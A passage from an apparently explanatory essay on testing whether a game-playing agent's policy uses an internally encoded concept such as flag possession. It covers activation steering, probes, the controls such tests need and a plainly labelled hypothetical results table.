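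The choice of scale may explain part of this. If an edit lowers the logit for attacking by 1.32, the probability of attacking falls from 50% to 21%, but only from 99.99% to 99.96%. The researchers found a similar pattern with log probabilities, but these also hardly change when a probability is close to 100%. The log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), would fall by 1.32 in both cases, so comparing them would be fairer.

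### What is missing from the first-person evidence

Searches of arXiv on 5 December 2026 found no study that edited how a first-person game agent encodes flag possession, a teammate's position or a nearby threat and then measured its actions. The searches covered the newest generalist game agents only partly, so such a study may exist. One obstacle is access to agents. Jucys and colleagues chose VPT partly because more advanced agents, such as DeepMind's SIMA, were not openly available.

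Robotics research has made more progress on this. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SteerAct* (2026) describes earlier work that found internal directions associated with which way and how fast a robot moves, and individual features that researchers could use to steer it. Many of these concepts describe the movement itself. Whether a teammate has the flag is less closely tied to any particular action, since the right response depends on where the agent is and what else is happening.

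### How the next frame can undo an edit

The status display can restore an edited fact, just as it can make up for a clamp on a single unit. Suppose that the agent has the flag, that 70% of the probe's score carries over from one step to the next, and that the new picture supplies the rest by pulling the score towards 1.1:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.7s<sub>t</sub> + 0.3 × 1.1.

After an edit lowers the probe's score to −1.1, the score rises to −0.44 on the next step and 0.02 on the one after. The probe's estimated probability that the agent has the flag is then back above 50%. For the FTW agent, these two steps take 0.13 seconds, much less time than running to the other base.

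In one test, Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 frames with plain red to wipe VPT's memory while it was chopping a tree. Once the normal picture returned, VPT's probability of attacking was back near 100% within a few frames. Its camera movements, which were less certain, took much longer to recover.

Language-model agents can face the same problem in text. In the grid world of *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the prompt at each decision lists every square the agent has revealed so far, so the agent does not have to remember the map. If a single edit changed what such an agent encodes about a square, the prompt at the next decision would still describe that square correctly, contradicting the edit.

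Repeating the edit at every step could remedy this, but a fixed push can build up. In the example above, subtracting 0.44w at every step would eventually drive the score to about −6.2, far beyond the intended −1.1. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this by computing the size of each push from the current state.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tracked how steering affected robots' internal states throughout a task. In successful attempts, the steered states stayed close to the average path of unsteered successes. In failed attempts, the states moved only part of the way there or returned to the path typical of unsteered failures. A researcher should therefore check that an edit lasted before concluding that the concept doesn't matter.

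### Copies, unfamiliar states and the wrong direction

Editing one of the FTW agent's LSTMs can leave a copy of the concept in the other LSTM, or in the external memory, where the agent reads it a second later. A new probe can reveal copies in the LSTMs, but the researcher also has to edit or block what the agent reads from the external memory.

*Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* (2022) accounted for coding shared across units by adding noise to groups of similar units as well as to single units. In one navigation task, disrupting units that track location did the most damage, whether singly or as a group. In another, disrupting even one unit of any type was catastrophic, which shows that the network is fragile but reveals little about what a particular unit contributes.

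Large or contradictory edits can put the network in a state it has never encountered. For example, an edit might encode "I have the flag" while other values still encode that the flag is at the opponents' base, which never happens in the game. If the agent then runs in circles, it may be responding to the contradiction rather than to the concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) addresses this by moving a network's activity along the curved region where its natural states lie, instead of in a straight line that may leave that region.

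The probe's direction may also have no influence on the policy. Suppose the policy's logit for heading home is u·h, with u = (1, 0, −2). In the worked example, this logit is −0.2 both before and after the push, because u·w = 0. The push changes the probe's output from 75% to 25%, but the chance of heading home stays the same. With u = (1, 0, 1), the same push would lower the logit by 1.32.

Even a perfect probe can give a misleading direction for changing a concept. For example, if one unit equals the concept plus noise and a second equals the same noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But when the concept changes during play, only the first unit changes, so the activations move in the direction (1, 0). Pushing them along the probe's weights would also change the second unit, which a change in the concept never does.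 *Steering LLMs?* (2026) draws a related distinction between the part of a network that detects a feature and the part that generates its effects.

The right direction for changing the concept would be the difference between the average hidden states when the concept is true and when it is false. Jaderberg and colleagues calculated this difference for their response maps. Matching the true and false cases by location would help keep the averages from reflecting other facts that accompany the concept.

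*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activity as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. It separates features that respond to the network's input from those that affect its output, and uses the distinction to choose features for steering. A similar check is possible for the FTW agent before running any games. If the linear transformation between the agent's fast LSTM and its policy maps the probe's direction to zero, changing the LSTM's activity along that direction cannot affect the current action, although it may still affect later ones.

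### A test for flag possession

"I have the flag" is a good concept to test because it predicts a clear choice. An agent halfway between the bases should usually head home if it has the opponents' flag and head for their base if it doesn't. The researcher would choose moments when no opponent is in view, the agent's own flag is at its base, and the teammate does not have the opponents' flag. Both routes should be open, so that the edited agent has a sensible alternative.

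The main edit would shift the hidden state of an agent without the flag until the probe's score reaches its usual value for an agent with the flag. The researcher would repeat this at every step for three seconds (45 steps), recalculating the size of the shift each time. The agent should then turn towards home, although it has nothing to deliver. In the reverse test, the researcher would shift a flag carrier's hidden state towards "I don't have the flag", and the agent should turn back to the opponents' base.

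Home should be on the agent's left in half of the trials and on its right in the other half. Otherwise, a push that simply makes the agent turn left could look like a change in flag possession. Invented results might look like this:

| Agent and edit | Heads home when home is on the left | Heads home when home is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, no edit | 15% | 15% |
| Has the flag, no edit | 90% | 90% |
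| No flag, pushed towards "I have the flag" | 60% | 60% |
| No flag, random push of equal size | 20% | 20% |
| No flag, push that only causes left turns | 70% | 5% |

Here the effect of the concept edit is 40 percentage points larger than that of the random push, which is 53% of the natural difference of 75 points. With 200 trials each for the concept edit and the random push, the standard error of the 40-point difference would be about 4.5 points.

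Random pushes may be a weak control. In a hidden state with hundreds of values, the state may hardly vary during play along most random directions, and the policy may barely respond to them. A more demanding control would take the difference between two randomly chosen recorded states and scale it to the size of the concept edit. The researcher should use many such directions, because the random vectors varied widely in Sokoban. A push towards an unrelated concept, such as "my shield is low", would also help to show whether the effect is specific to the flag.

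A sensible first test would use recordings, which take much less compute than new games. The researcher would run the network on recorded frames with and without the edit, using the same random draws for the policy's vector in both runs, and compare the log odds of turning towards home. New games would then show whether small changes at each step add up to a different route.

The status display would still show the true state throughout the test, contradicting the edit. A second version could show the agent a false symbol that matches the edit, with a control in which only the symbol changes. If the agent heads home only when both the hidden state and the symbol are changed, the display was probably correcting the hidden state in the first version.

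Swapping the full hidden state would test whether the result depends on the probe. The researcher would pair moments with similar locations, views and health, one with the flag and one without, then exchange the states of both LSTMs between them. Control swaps would use pairs with the same flag status. If the agent's route changes much more when flag status differs, the hidden state contains information about the flag that affects behaviour, even if the probe's direction had no effect.

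Erasing the concept would show whether the agent needs it in ordinary play. If the policy relies on the concept, an agent with the flag should head home less often after the edit, and an agent without the flag should head for the opponents' base less often. The two should behave more alike, but both should still avoid walls and tag opponents normally.

If the agent's route does not change, the researcher should first check that the probe's score stayed at its target, then use new probes to look for other copies of the concept. If the edit lasted, the new probes find no copies, and full swaps also have no effect, this would be strong evidence that the policy does not rely on its memory of flag possession when choosing between the bases. The agent might still read flag possession directly from the screen at each step.
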